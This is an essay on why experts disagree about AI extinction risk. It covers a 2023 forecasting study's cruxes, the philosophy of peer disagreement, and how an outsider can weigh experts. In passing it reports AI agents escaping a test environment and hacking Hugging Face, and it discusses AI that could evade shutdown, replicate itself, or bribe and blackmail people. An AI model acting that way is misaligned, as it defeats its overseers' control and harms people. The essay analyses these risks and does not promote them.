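Both groups were confident that AI would surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought that robots would lag behind software and that companies and governments would be slow to adopt new AI systems. The median skeptic gave a 20 percent chance that society would develop AI that surpasses people but not deploy it widely, compared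 with 4 percent for the median concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could act in the physical world by hiring, bribing or blackmailing people, and that human-level AI would speed up its own improvement.

The skeptics also doubted that a powerful AI would have a goal that required killing everyone. They thought such goals were a small part of a very large range of possible goals, and that deception and violence were inefficient ways of getting things done. The concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would lead an AI to compete with people for resources.

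The two groups' forecasts of "severe outcomes" over the next thousand years are close, at 40 and 30 percent. These outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI. The similar forecasts don't show that the two sides disagree only about when the danger will arrive, because the broader definition narrows the gap more than the longer period does. Before 2100, the groups differ by a factor of 167 on existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five on the broad set of outcomes. Lengthening the period to a thousand years reduces that factor to 1.3.

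The agreement is also of limited use to a government. The concerned group places nearly all of its 40 percent probability in this century, while the skeptics place about half of theirs after 2200, when today's precautions may matter very little. Still, the skeptics' estimate of a 7.6 percent chance of a severe outcome within a lifetime shows concern. Several of them objected to being called skeptics, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

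### The search for cruxes

If the dispute rested on a fact that would soon be known, the two sides could agree to wait for it. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each to answer, and four more that took about an hour each. Nearly all of these questions would resolve by 2030.

For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. The organizers could then calculate the forecast if it did not happen, because the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the person's present forecast. Suppose someone's present forecast is 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid being shut down, and would raise her forecast to 28 percent if that happened.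 If it does not happen, her forecast must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7 percent.

The crux that would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and would hardly move either way. Yael put it at 22.9 percent and would go up to 30.5 if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4 if it did not. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by about one point, or roughly 5 percent.

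Even that small gain comes mostly from the case where METR finds no such abilities, which would make concerned participants slightly less worried. If METR did find them, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but the gap would still be very large, and between Yael and Blake it would be wider than before.

The skeptics' cruxes look weak partly because anyone with a very low forecast must expect it to stay low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of going up to 1 percent, since that chance alone would account for the whole 0.1 percent. The method may also understate the cruxes' combined effect, because nobody asked participants how they would react if several came true at once.

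The two groups would also change their minds in response to different developments. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2 percent but would not change the median skeptic's. Skeptics gave more weight to progress in lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Some popular topics, such as whether AI would raise American economic growth to 4 percent a year, would not change the median participant's estimate in either group.

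### How often alarming predictions come true

The remaining disagreement comes from where the two sides start. Skeptics think of the many predictions that a technology would transform or destroy society, and mention the Y2K computer bug, which caused far less trouble than people had feared. In their experience, the world changes slowly and clever theories about it tend to fail. Concerned participants start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both sides accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that humanity will die out after hundreds of thousands of years, as skeptics think, or that it will survive alongside something much smarter than itself, as concerned participants think.

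One participant described this as a choice between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. The choice can greatly change the estimated risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 25 percent given the ones before. The risk is then 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1 percent. Suppose instead that survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 95 percent. The probability of survival is then 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent risk of catastrophe. Neither set of inputs looks absurd, yet the results are close to the two groups' initial forecasts.

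Such a starting point is hard to shift by argument. For a skeptic to move from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, her odds must rise from 1:832 to 1:4, which takes evidence 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A thought experiment she has already heard, from someone whose reasoning she distrusts, is much weaker evidence than that. By the same arithmetic, the fact that nothing terrible has happened so far does little to lower the concerned side's estimates, because they did not expect it to have happened yet.

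This explanation fits the evidence better than the others, but the case for it rests partly on the others having failed. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what participants wrote and did not test whether the same people would divide the same way over another subject. The tournament results suggest they might, since experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a generally gloomier outlook cannot fully explain the disagreement.

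### Social pressure and trust

People may also hold on to their forecasts because their friends, colleagues or employers share them. Among the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and prominent alignment researchers for the concerned group. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if those researchers became less worried.

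Rosenberg and colleagues think a charitable explanation for this is more likely than tribal loyalty. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, whereas you learn much less when the people who change their minds are ones whose reasoning you already distrust. Only one skeptic openly deferred to the crowd, doubling a forecast to 0.02 percent because most other forecasts were higher.

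The tournament results show some sign of less rational motives. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. This could be because people look for confirmation of their views when no result can embarrass them, or because they sincerely believe that the danger is some way off. Neither study varied the social pressure on participants, for example by hiding everyone's affiliation, so its effect is unknown. The distrust is better documented and is enough to explain why hearing the other side's opinion changed so little.

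### Cruxes that events have overtaken

One of the 2030 questions already has its answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A panel at Open Philanthropy formally decides whether AI supplied the key pieces, but it is hard to see how the panel could say no.

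| Crux, by 2030 | Chance given in 2023 (concerned / skeptical) | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens (concerned / skeptical) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.20% | Level on one benchmark |
| Developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Some of the behavior has occurred |
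| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Hugging Face escape is partial evidence |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | No sign of it from Christiano, one of the five |

Both sides had thought the mathematical result unlikely, though the skeptics' estimate was closer. Their own forecasts imply that it should make almost no difference to the gap between them. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12 percent if the result happened and 0.10 percent if it did not. The concerned group put it at 20 percent if the result happened and about 24 percent if it did not, so the result should, if anything, have made them slightly less worried. Christiano has reacted the other way to AI's success in mathematics.

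AI systems are close to meeting the condition set by the forecasting crux. Several are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a continuing test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity is not quite enough, because the crux requires them to outperform a team on a set of 100 questions of specified kinds.

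The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face engaged in autonomous hacking, one of the behaviors listed in the "power-seeking" question. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and stopping a test run does not clearly count. METR or a similar group would have to conclude that a model could copy itself and survive determined efforts to shut it down, and escaping from a badly sealed sandbox does not show that.

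It is harder to tell whether the participants have changed their forecasts as they said they would. Rosenberg and colleagues published the forecasts under aliases, so an outsider cannot match the predictions of 2023 to anyone's present opinion. The predictions themselves may also be unreliable. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them cut their forecasts within weeks when politicians and the public began to pay attention. The concerned group was also asked how its forecast would change after two AI disasters of increasing size. After ten minutes' thought, the median answer was a rise to 37 percent, but after about an hour it was a fall to 17 percent. To learn how the proofs of 2026 have affected the gap, the institute would have to ask the same 22 people the original question again.

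## Should an expert change her mind when an equally able expert disagrees?

Neither side in the 2023 study was much persuaded by the other's arguments. Yet everyone knew that intelligent, careful people had considered the same question and reached a very different estimate. Perhaps that alone should have led them to adjust their own estimates, whatever they thought of the arguments. Philosophers have debated the general question for about twenty years, mostly with examples much simpler than AI.

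The debate is about epistemic peers. Someone is your **epistemic peer** on a question if she is as well informed about it as you are and as likely to judge it correctly. Two people can be peers in arithmetic without being peers in politics. According to **conciliationism**, you must move substantially toward a peer's opinion when you learn that she disagrees with you. On a **steadfast view**, you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged.

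### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the bill equally. You do the sum in your head and get $43 each, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, each of you was right equally often. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely, and most of his opponents accept that you should become much less confident.

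A peer's answer is useful because people cannot find all their own mistakes by thinking harder. Someone who has made an arithmetic mistake often feels as sure as someone who has not. Christensen compares disagreement between peers to two watches of the same make, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

He uses a medical case to argue for moving about halfway toward an equal's view. A doctor gives diagnosis A a probability of 65 percent and diagnosis B 35 percent, while her colleague reverses the figures. If she knows that the colleague is slightly more reliable, she should treat the patient for B, even though her own reasoning still favors A. That means moving more than halfway toward someone only slightly more reliable, so it would be odd to stop well short of halfway for an equal.

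### The equal weight view and the independence principle

The best-known version of conciliationism is the equal weight view, which Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines by looking back to before the disagreement. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had in advance that you would be right if such a disagreement arose. "In advance" means before you thought the question through and heard the adviser's answer. In symbols, where C stands for the circumstances of the disagreement:

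P(I am right, now that we disagree) = P(I would be right | we disagree in circumstances C), judged in advance

Elga argues that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you would have expected that to be before the disagreement. He counts someone as your peer if you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be mistaken, so when you disagree with a peer, you should be 50 percent confident that you are right. If you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected her to be the mistaken one in 80 percent of your hot-day disagreements, you may be 80 percent confident in those cases. The same rule covers advisers who are better or worse than you.

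For questions that call for a probability, the rule uses the probability you would have given in advance, on the supposition that you and your adviser would reach these two assessments. For example, an AI researcher who has not yet studied the risk of existential catastrophe might ask what she should believe if she arrived at 20 percent and an equally able colleague arrived at 0.12 percent. If she thinks each of them is equally likely to be the one who read the evidence correctly, her answer is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 10 percent. Other ways of combining the two figures give much lower results.

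An expert who gives a peer's judgment equal weight can end up more confident than either of them was at first, rather than settling on the average. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines someone who is 92 percent sure of a claim and would be surer if she did not worry about having made a mistake. She then learns that a peer, who reasoned in much the same way, is 91 percent sure. Her confidence should rise above 92 percent, because the peer's similar answer gives her less reason to worry.

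Elga's main argument for the equal weight view uses a long series of horse races. You and a friend judge the finishes by eye, and you start out thinking she is as good at it as you are. Suppose you were entitled to be 70 percent confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you should expect to have been right in about 70 of them, so you should be almost certain that you are the better judge. But you never learned who won any of the races. You only compared your verdicts with hers and counted most of your own as correct, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should not have favored yourself.

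According to Christensen's **independence principle**, when you assess how reliable an opponent's belief is to decide whether to change your own, you must not rely on the reasoning behind your own belief about the disputed matter. So you can't argue that your friend must have made the mistake because Horse A did win.

Conciliationism depends on this principle. In the restaurant, everything you know apart from the calculation itself suggests that your friend is as likely to be right as you are. Only your own calculation favors $43 over $45, and her answer gives you reason to doubt it. If you could use that calculation to show that she is wrong, you would never have to give weight to a peer who disagreed with you, and an amateur could dismiss an entire profession in the same way.

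Independence is a rule for assessing an opponent, but you need a further rule for how that assessment should affect your belief. Christensen compares two such rules. The stricter one requires you to move toward your opponent's view unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge. The milder one requires you to move only to the extent that you have independent reason to think your opponent is about as good a judge as you are.

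He prefers the milder rule because of the case of a man in an aluminum foil hat who believes that nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes so much that you have almost no independent basis for assessing him. The stricter rule would then force you to take him seriously, but the milder one would not. For AI, this means that an expert has to move only toward the views of people whose competence she can recognize on grounds outside the dispute, not toward those of everyone with an opinion about extinction.

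### Does it matter who has read the evidence correctly?

Thomas Kelly first defended a much tougher position, the right-reasons view, in his 2005 paper *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. He argued that known disagreement is not a good reason for skepticism. On this view, if two people share the same evidence and only one has assessed it correctly, she may keep her opinion and the other should change his.

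Christensen replies with a case in which you calculate that each diner owes $43, but the 17 brilliant mental calculators eating with you all get $45. He argues that keeping full confidence in $43 would be grossly irrational, even if $43 happened to be correct. He also describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she was earlier given a drug that makes 99 percent of people get such calculations wrong. He says she must have the dose checked, even if she is one of the 1 percent who still get them right.

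Kelly later accepted part of this. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof, but every colleague she shows it to calls it unsound. Kelly argues that she should become less confident, because she cannot be certain she has made no mistake. His revised position, the total evidence view, is that a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it.

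Kelly thinks conciliationists neglect the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. You read it correctly and say 0.2, while your peer misreads it and says 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, whatever the evidence had been. Kelly thinks the reasonable answer is between 0.2 and 0.5, because the evidence still counts. In a second case, the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer says 0.7 and the other 0.9. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.8, but averaging two misreadings seems much too easy a way to reach a rational belief.

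Christensen agrees that the pair at 0.8 are not rational. He thinks conciliationism describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, and does not correct earlier mistakes. Someone who misread the original evidence still has a separate reason to revise her view.

He also explains why the person who was right should go all the way to 0.5. Her peer's opinion is the only outside check she has on her own. He compares her to a volunteer in a drug trial who may have taken a pill that impairs algebra. The volunteer should distrust her own answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander who solves the same problem has no reason to worry about the pill.

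I find neither side's verdict on the exact number compelling, but the gap between them is small for a subject like AI.

 

Kelly accepts that other people's opinions can outweigh the original evidence when that evidence is thin and many peers have judged it independently. The direct evidence about an AI catastrophe is thin, since none has happened and no accepted theory predicts one. So even on Kelly's view, an expert should give other experts' opinions considerable weight.

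Agreement among peers is weaker evidence when they didn't form their views independently. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction about language, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Many had presumably adopted their teachers' opinions, so counting the people on each side would exaggerate the evidence for both views. The same caution applies to AI researchers who learned their views on extinction from the same few colleagues.

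### Trusting one's own judgment

Other steadfast replies appeal to something special about one's own position. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, admits that people who reject his political and philosophical opinions know the same arguments and are at least as good at evaluating them. He is inclined to think that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. A scientist who has spent decades building neural networks may well have a feel for them that she cannot put into words, but so may an opponent with the same experience. Christensen objects that the disagreement itself cannot show which of two people has the insight, so van Inwagen would need some independent sign that he is the one who has it.

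In *Not just a truthometer*, David Enoch argues from the first-person point of view that you cannot treat yourself as one measuring instrument among others. Part of your evidence about a peer's reliability is how often you think she has been right, and you think she has just been wrong. So unless you have a special reason to doubt yourself, you may trust yourself somewhat more than her.

An example from Christensen suggests a reply. Two equally good weather forecasters are about to study the same data. Beforehand, both would say that if one arrived at 45 percent and the other at 55, each would be equally likely to have made a mistake. Each also knows that she will find her own reasoning convincing, so she learns nothing new about who is right when she does.

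Jennifer Lackey considers a version of the restaurant case in which you work out the bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend appears to do the same but announces $45. Many people feel that you should hardly change your mind. Lackey concludes that strongly justified confidence can itself count against an opponent, so the independence principle is false.

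Christensen accepts the verdict but thinks it fits the principle. Two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of you may be joking, lying or hallucinating. You can rule out most of these for yourself but not for your friend, because you have what Lackey calls "personal information" about your own state of mind. This reasoning doesn't depend on your answer of $43, and you could have gone through it before the bill arrived. The same reasoning does not work for ordinary mental arithmetic, where the most likely explanation is a simple slip, which you cannot rule out by looking inward.

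Forecasting AI catastrophe is much more like doing mental arithmetic than using a calculator. Hinton and LeCun both regard such figures as guesswork. If their methods are that unreliable, an ordinary error of judgment is the obvious explanation for their disagreement, and neither man can rule out that the error is his own. Huang's "0% chance" has the certainty that Lackey's argument requires, but he has nothing as reliable as a calculator to justify it.

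### Can both experts be reasonable?

The argument so far assumes that when peers with the same evidence disagree, at least one has made a mistake. This follows from the **uniqueness thesis**, the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational. **Permissivism** is the opposing view that the same evidence can make several levels of confidence rational.

Kelly thinks that the equal weight view needs uniqueness, the claim that a given body of evidence makes only one opinion rational. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 0.7, a peer gives it slightly less, and each of you has always considered the other's figure perfectly reasonable. If you are both right about that, learning that somebody actually holds the other opinion reveals no error, and it is hard to see why either of you must change your probability. Uniqueness would rule out such a case,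 but it is a strong claim. For a Bayesian, someone who represents beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence, it means that only one set of starting probabilities is rational. Orthodox Bayesians allow any starting probabilities that are consistent with one another.

The two sides in the 2023 study seemed to differ mainly in their starting assumptions. On the orthodox Bayesian view, someone who begins by expecting alarming predictions to fail could rationally put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent, while someone who begins by expecting a smarter species to displace a weaker one could rationally put it at 20 percent.

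Christensen finds this position unstable when something important depends on the answer. In a version of his medical case, the doctor's preferred diagnosis requires an excruciating treatment. She could hardly tell her colleague that his diagnosis is just as well supported as hers, but that she will order the painful treatment because she happens to have reached a different opinion. He adds that even if permissivism is true, people who disagree still have reason to revise their opinions. The range of reasonable opinions has limits, and the further apart two people are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is outside it. Two estimates that differ by a few percentage points may both be reasonable, but two that differ by a factor of 167 can both be reasonable only under a very permissive standard.

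### Does conciliationism refute itself?

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that someone who believes the equal weight view would therefore have to lower her confidence in it. If she were 90 percent confident in the view and an equally able colleague were 10 percent confident, she would end up at 50 percent and no longer believe the rule she had followed.

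Christensen conceded the point in an interview with 3:16 AM. He said he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent people in his field accepted it, but suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allowed. His concession does not show that conciliationism is false, since a theory can be true even if nobody is entitled to be sure of it.

Other defenders have tried to escape the problem. Bogardus (2009) distinguishes between knowledge from reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance. If a philosopher can see for herself that the equal weight view is correct, a colleague's report to the contrary may count for less. But a steadfast philosopher can claim to see the opposite just as directly. In a later paper, Elga accepted that the equal weight view undermines itself and proposed an exception for disputes about disagreement. He argued that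 any basic rule for forming beliefs has to take its own correctness for granted.

Steadfast views have no such trouble, but that is weak evidence in their favor, because a view can be consistent with itself and still be wrong. Kelly's early paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, openly applies the steadfast view to itself. Because he thought that disagreement was no reason for doubt, he did not count other people's rejection of that thesis as a reason to doubt it.

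The objection is less damaging in practice than in theory. An AI expert does not need to be certain that conciliationism is true to adjust her view when a colleague disagrees. If she thinks it equally likely that she should move halfway toward her colleague's view or not move at all, a smaller move is a sensible compromise.

### Tangled disputes

Another common objection is that the equal weight view would leave people with no firm opinions. Thoughtful people disagree about almost every important question in politics, religion and philosophy, so someone who holds this view would apparently have to suspend judgment on all of them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

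Christensen is willing to accept much of this loss of firm opinions. Disagreement is common where evidence is poor or people are bad at judging it, and people should be less confident in those areas. He admits that research may go better when scientists defend rival theories with more confidence than is justified. For AI risk, the loss is also less serious than it sounds. An expert who moves from 20 percent to 10, or from 0.12 percent to 10, still has an opinion, and a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe would justify a great deal of precaution.

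Elga tries to avoid the consequence instead. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. She may think Beth is intelligent and honest, but she does not count her as a peer on that question, so the equal weight view does not require her to move halfway toward Beth's opinion.

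One could object that Ann should treat the whole group of questions as a single dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that this would remove so much of her moral outlook that she would no longer have a definite opinion of Beth's judgment. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but Ann's moral views bear on whether those abilities make someone a good judge of ethics.

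Christensen thinks Ann may still be able to assess Beth roughly, because she knows that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to change one's mind fades gradually as a dispute widens, because the independent evidence about the opponent gets weaker. This seems more plausible than a sudden switch from having an opinion of Beth to having none.

Wide disagreement can also be evidence that someone is a bad judge. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs, of which 99 percent are 98 percent accurate and the rest are 1 percent accurate. You have excellent reason to think yours is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no question, the chance that yours is right falls from 98 percent to about 60. If the two contradict each other on 17 unrelated questions, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs,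 and you can go back to trusting yours. This reasoning works only if you start with better evidence about your own almanac and the questions are largely independent. Seventeen disagreements that all followed from one underlying assumption would be much weaker evidence that the stranger's almanac is bad.

### Hinton and LeCun

Hinton and LeCun seem like peers because they shared a prize for the same work. They may not see each other that way, because they also disagree about what current AI systems are like, how soon much more powerful ones could arrive, and why AI agents have misbehaved.

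Suppose LeCun sets aside only his reasoning about extinction. He still thinks Hinton is wrong about what present systems are like and how fast they will improve, so he would expect Hinton to be wrong about where they lead. Hinton could reason the same way about LeCun. On Elga's account, neither has to treat the other as a peer. If either thought the other was wrong often enough about related questions, learning that the other disagreed should even make him more confident.

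Elga observes that the people we count as peers on a controversial question tend to share our views on related ones. This would explain some of what happened in the 2023 study. The participants' cruxes fit this pattern, since each group expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

But the excuse is weaker for the two scientists than for Ann and Beth. Hinton and LeCun agree about how neural networks are built and trained, and each can judge the other's scientific record without first settling their dispute about extinction. Their disputes on related questions are also mostly factual, and events will settle some of them within a few years. The two broader camps have another reason to respect each other, because their short-run forecasts in the 2022 tournament proved about equally accurate.

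That evidence is not decisive, because the two sides also disagree about what makes someone a good judge of long-run risk. A skeptic may value a forecasting record, while a worried expert may value knowledge of the technology. Ann faces a similar difficulty in deciding which of Beth's abilities matter for ethics. LeCun's complaint that many people in AI safety have an agenda is the right kind of reason to discount their views, since the independence principle allows him to discount people for bias. But he would need evidence that the complaint applies to Hinton as well as to the movement.

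On balance, both men have good reason to move somewhat toward each other's views, but they don't have to meet in the middle. Nobody has a formula for how far they should move. Christensen admits that conciliationists are far from having one and adds that their opponents have done no better.

### A decision maker who is not a party to the dispute

Conciliationists sometimes ask a person in a dispute to imagine how it would look to an outsider, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* does. A minister who has to decide about AI is already an outsider with no estimate of her own to defend, and most of the steadfast arguments give her no reason to side with either expert.

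The expert who has read the evidence correctly may be entitled to stand firm, but the minister would have to know which expert that is. If both rely on insights they cannot communicate, she cannot use those insights to choose between them. Enoch's argument that each expert has reason to trust himself gives her no reason to prefer either one. She also lacks the personal information that lets someone doing a careful calculation rule out mistakes on their own part. If she accepted permissivism, she might conclude that both experts are reasonable, but she would still have to choose a policy.

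LeCun can discount Hinton's judgment because he thinks Hinton is wrong about present systems, but a minister with no view about present systems has no such reason to discount either of them. If the two experts contradict each other on many related questions, she learns that one of them is probably very unreliable, but not which one.

The total evidence view is a partial exception. Christensen agrees with Kelly that a competent third party should take the original evidence into account. If that evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one expert says 0.2 and the other 0.8, the third party should end up below 0.5. A minister or her staff may be able to follow some of the arguments about AI well enough to do this. Where they cannot, she has only the experts' opinions to go on, and Kelly accepts that someone who knows only what a group of peers believe should give their opinions equal weight.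 The two schools therefore give her much the same advice, although they disagree about what the experts themselves should do.

Unlike the experts, the minister may count the same opinion twice if they have already adjusted their estimates to take account of one another. Suppose the expert at 20 percent moves toward the skeptic and reports 10 percent, while the skeptic stays at 0.12 percent. The average of the two reports is about 5 percent, half the average of their original estimates, so the skeptic has gained influence by refusing to move. The minister should therefore ask each expert for two figures, one based on the expert's own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of what other experts think.

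The minister also does not have to treat the two experts as equals. Elga argues that the weight an adviser deserves depends on how likely he would have seemed to be right before anyone heard his answer. Elga does not say how to estimate that for weather forecasters, dentists or anyone else, because he thinks the method differs from one subject to another. For AI, the minister has to look for evidence about the experts that does not depend on first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

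## How can an outsider tell which experts deserve more weight?

A minister who cannot judge the technical arguments about AI can still learn something about the people who make them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares someone in her position to a juror, who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how well they see. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between experts: the arguments they exchange, how many other experts agree with each one, how others rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

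The minister also has to ask what each person is an expert on. For Goldman, a real expert knows many truths about a field and can use them to answer new questions correctly. Hinton and LeCun both meet that standard for neural networks, but nobody has yet had a chance to meet it for AI catastrophes. Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expertise, which is knowing the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Many AI researchers may lack even that on this subject, since most of those surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had never heard of instrumental convergence.

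### Who answers the other side's arguments?

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if an outsider can check it and esoteric if only people in the field can. For example, the claim that AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is exoteric, and both sides accept it, while the claim that training teaches agents to seek power is esoteric. Experts rely heavily on esoteric statements in their arguments, and outsiders also struggle to judge how strongly those statements support the conclusion.

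Some writers who are worried about AI want outsiders to judge the arguments themselves, despite their lack of expertise. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, advises readers to compare the two sides' reasoning. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, calls this approach extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over any novice. It also doubts that novices can reliably do better by assessing the experts instead.

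Goldman is a little more hopeful. If one expert answers every point her opponent raises, and the opponent never answers hers, a novice can take this as a sign that she knows more, even without understanding the answers. Huang's "0% chance" does badly on this test, as do the officials who dismissed Coxon's warning without addressing it. But in the 2023 study, the skeptics and the concerned participants had replies to each other's main arguments. So the test can rule out some poor advisers, but it doesn't show which side's best people know more. Goldman also warns against trusting quick, smooth answers, which may only show that someone is a practiced debater.

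### Why a hundred experts may count as one

More than 300 AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to If Anyone Builds It. How much weight a minister should give that number depends on how the signatories formed their opinions. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If you already know the guru's opinion, counting his followers gives you no further evidence about whether it is true.

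He proves the point with Bayes' rule. One expert's belief in a claim H is evidence for H if she is more likely to believe it when it is true than when it is false. If two experts, X and Y, both believe H, the strength of the evidence is the product of two ratios:

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

× P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

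If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y adds no evidence. Y also adds none if Y copies X only 80 percent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to copy X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose the minister starts with a 10 percent probability that AI is heading for catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks X is three times as likely to be worried if it is as if it isn't, so X's warning moves her to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. If a hundred colleagues then agree with X, but would have done so whether X was right or wrong, she stays at 25 percent. Agreement from a single colleague who is twice as likely to agree with X when X is right as when X is wrong would move her to 6 to 9, or 40 percent.

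Some experts in the 2022 tournament said they had based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, according to Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Superforecasters replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. If ten experts had taken their numbers from Ord, a minister who treated their forecasts as ten separate opinions would have been counting Ord's opinion ten times.

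Usually, experts are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n equally accurate experts make errors that all have the same correlation ρ with one another, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as informative as that of this many independent experts:

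n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and a million would provide no more than two. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred experts provide about as much as 1.25 independent ones.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI experts, but there are reasons to think it is high on both sides. Worried researchers often read the same essays and work for the same few organizations. Skeptics rely on the same history of technological scares that came to nothing, and many superforecasters talk on a shared forum. The minister should therefore ask how people reached their opinions before she counts them. A researcher who heard the case for concern, looked hard for mistakes in it and was reluctantly persuaded deserves more weight than several who adopted the concern from their supervisors. The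 same is true of someone who left the worried camp after similar scrutiny.

### Credentials and careers

Three men shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, and two of them are now very worried about it. Goldman treats credentials and ratings as another form of agreement among experts, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The award shows that computer scientists admire the three men's work on neural networks. It is much weaker evidence about who is the best judge of extinction risk, which is a different subject with no recognized qualification. Superforecasters earned their credential by making accurate forecasts, but on other questions.

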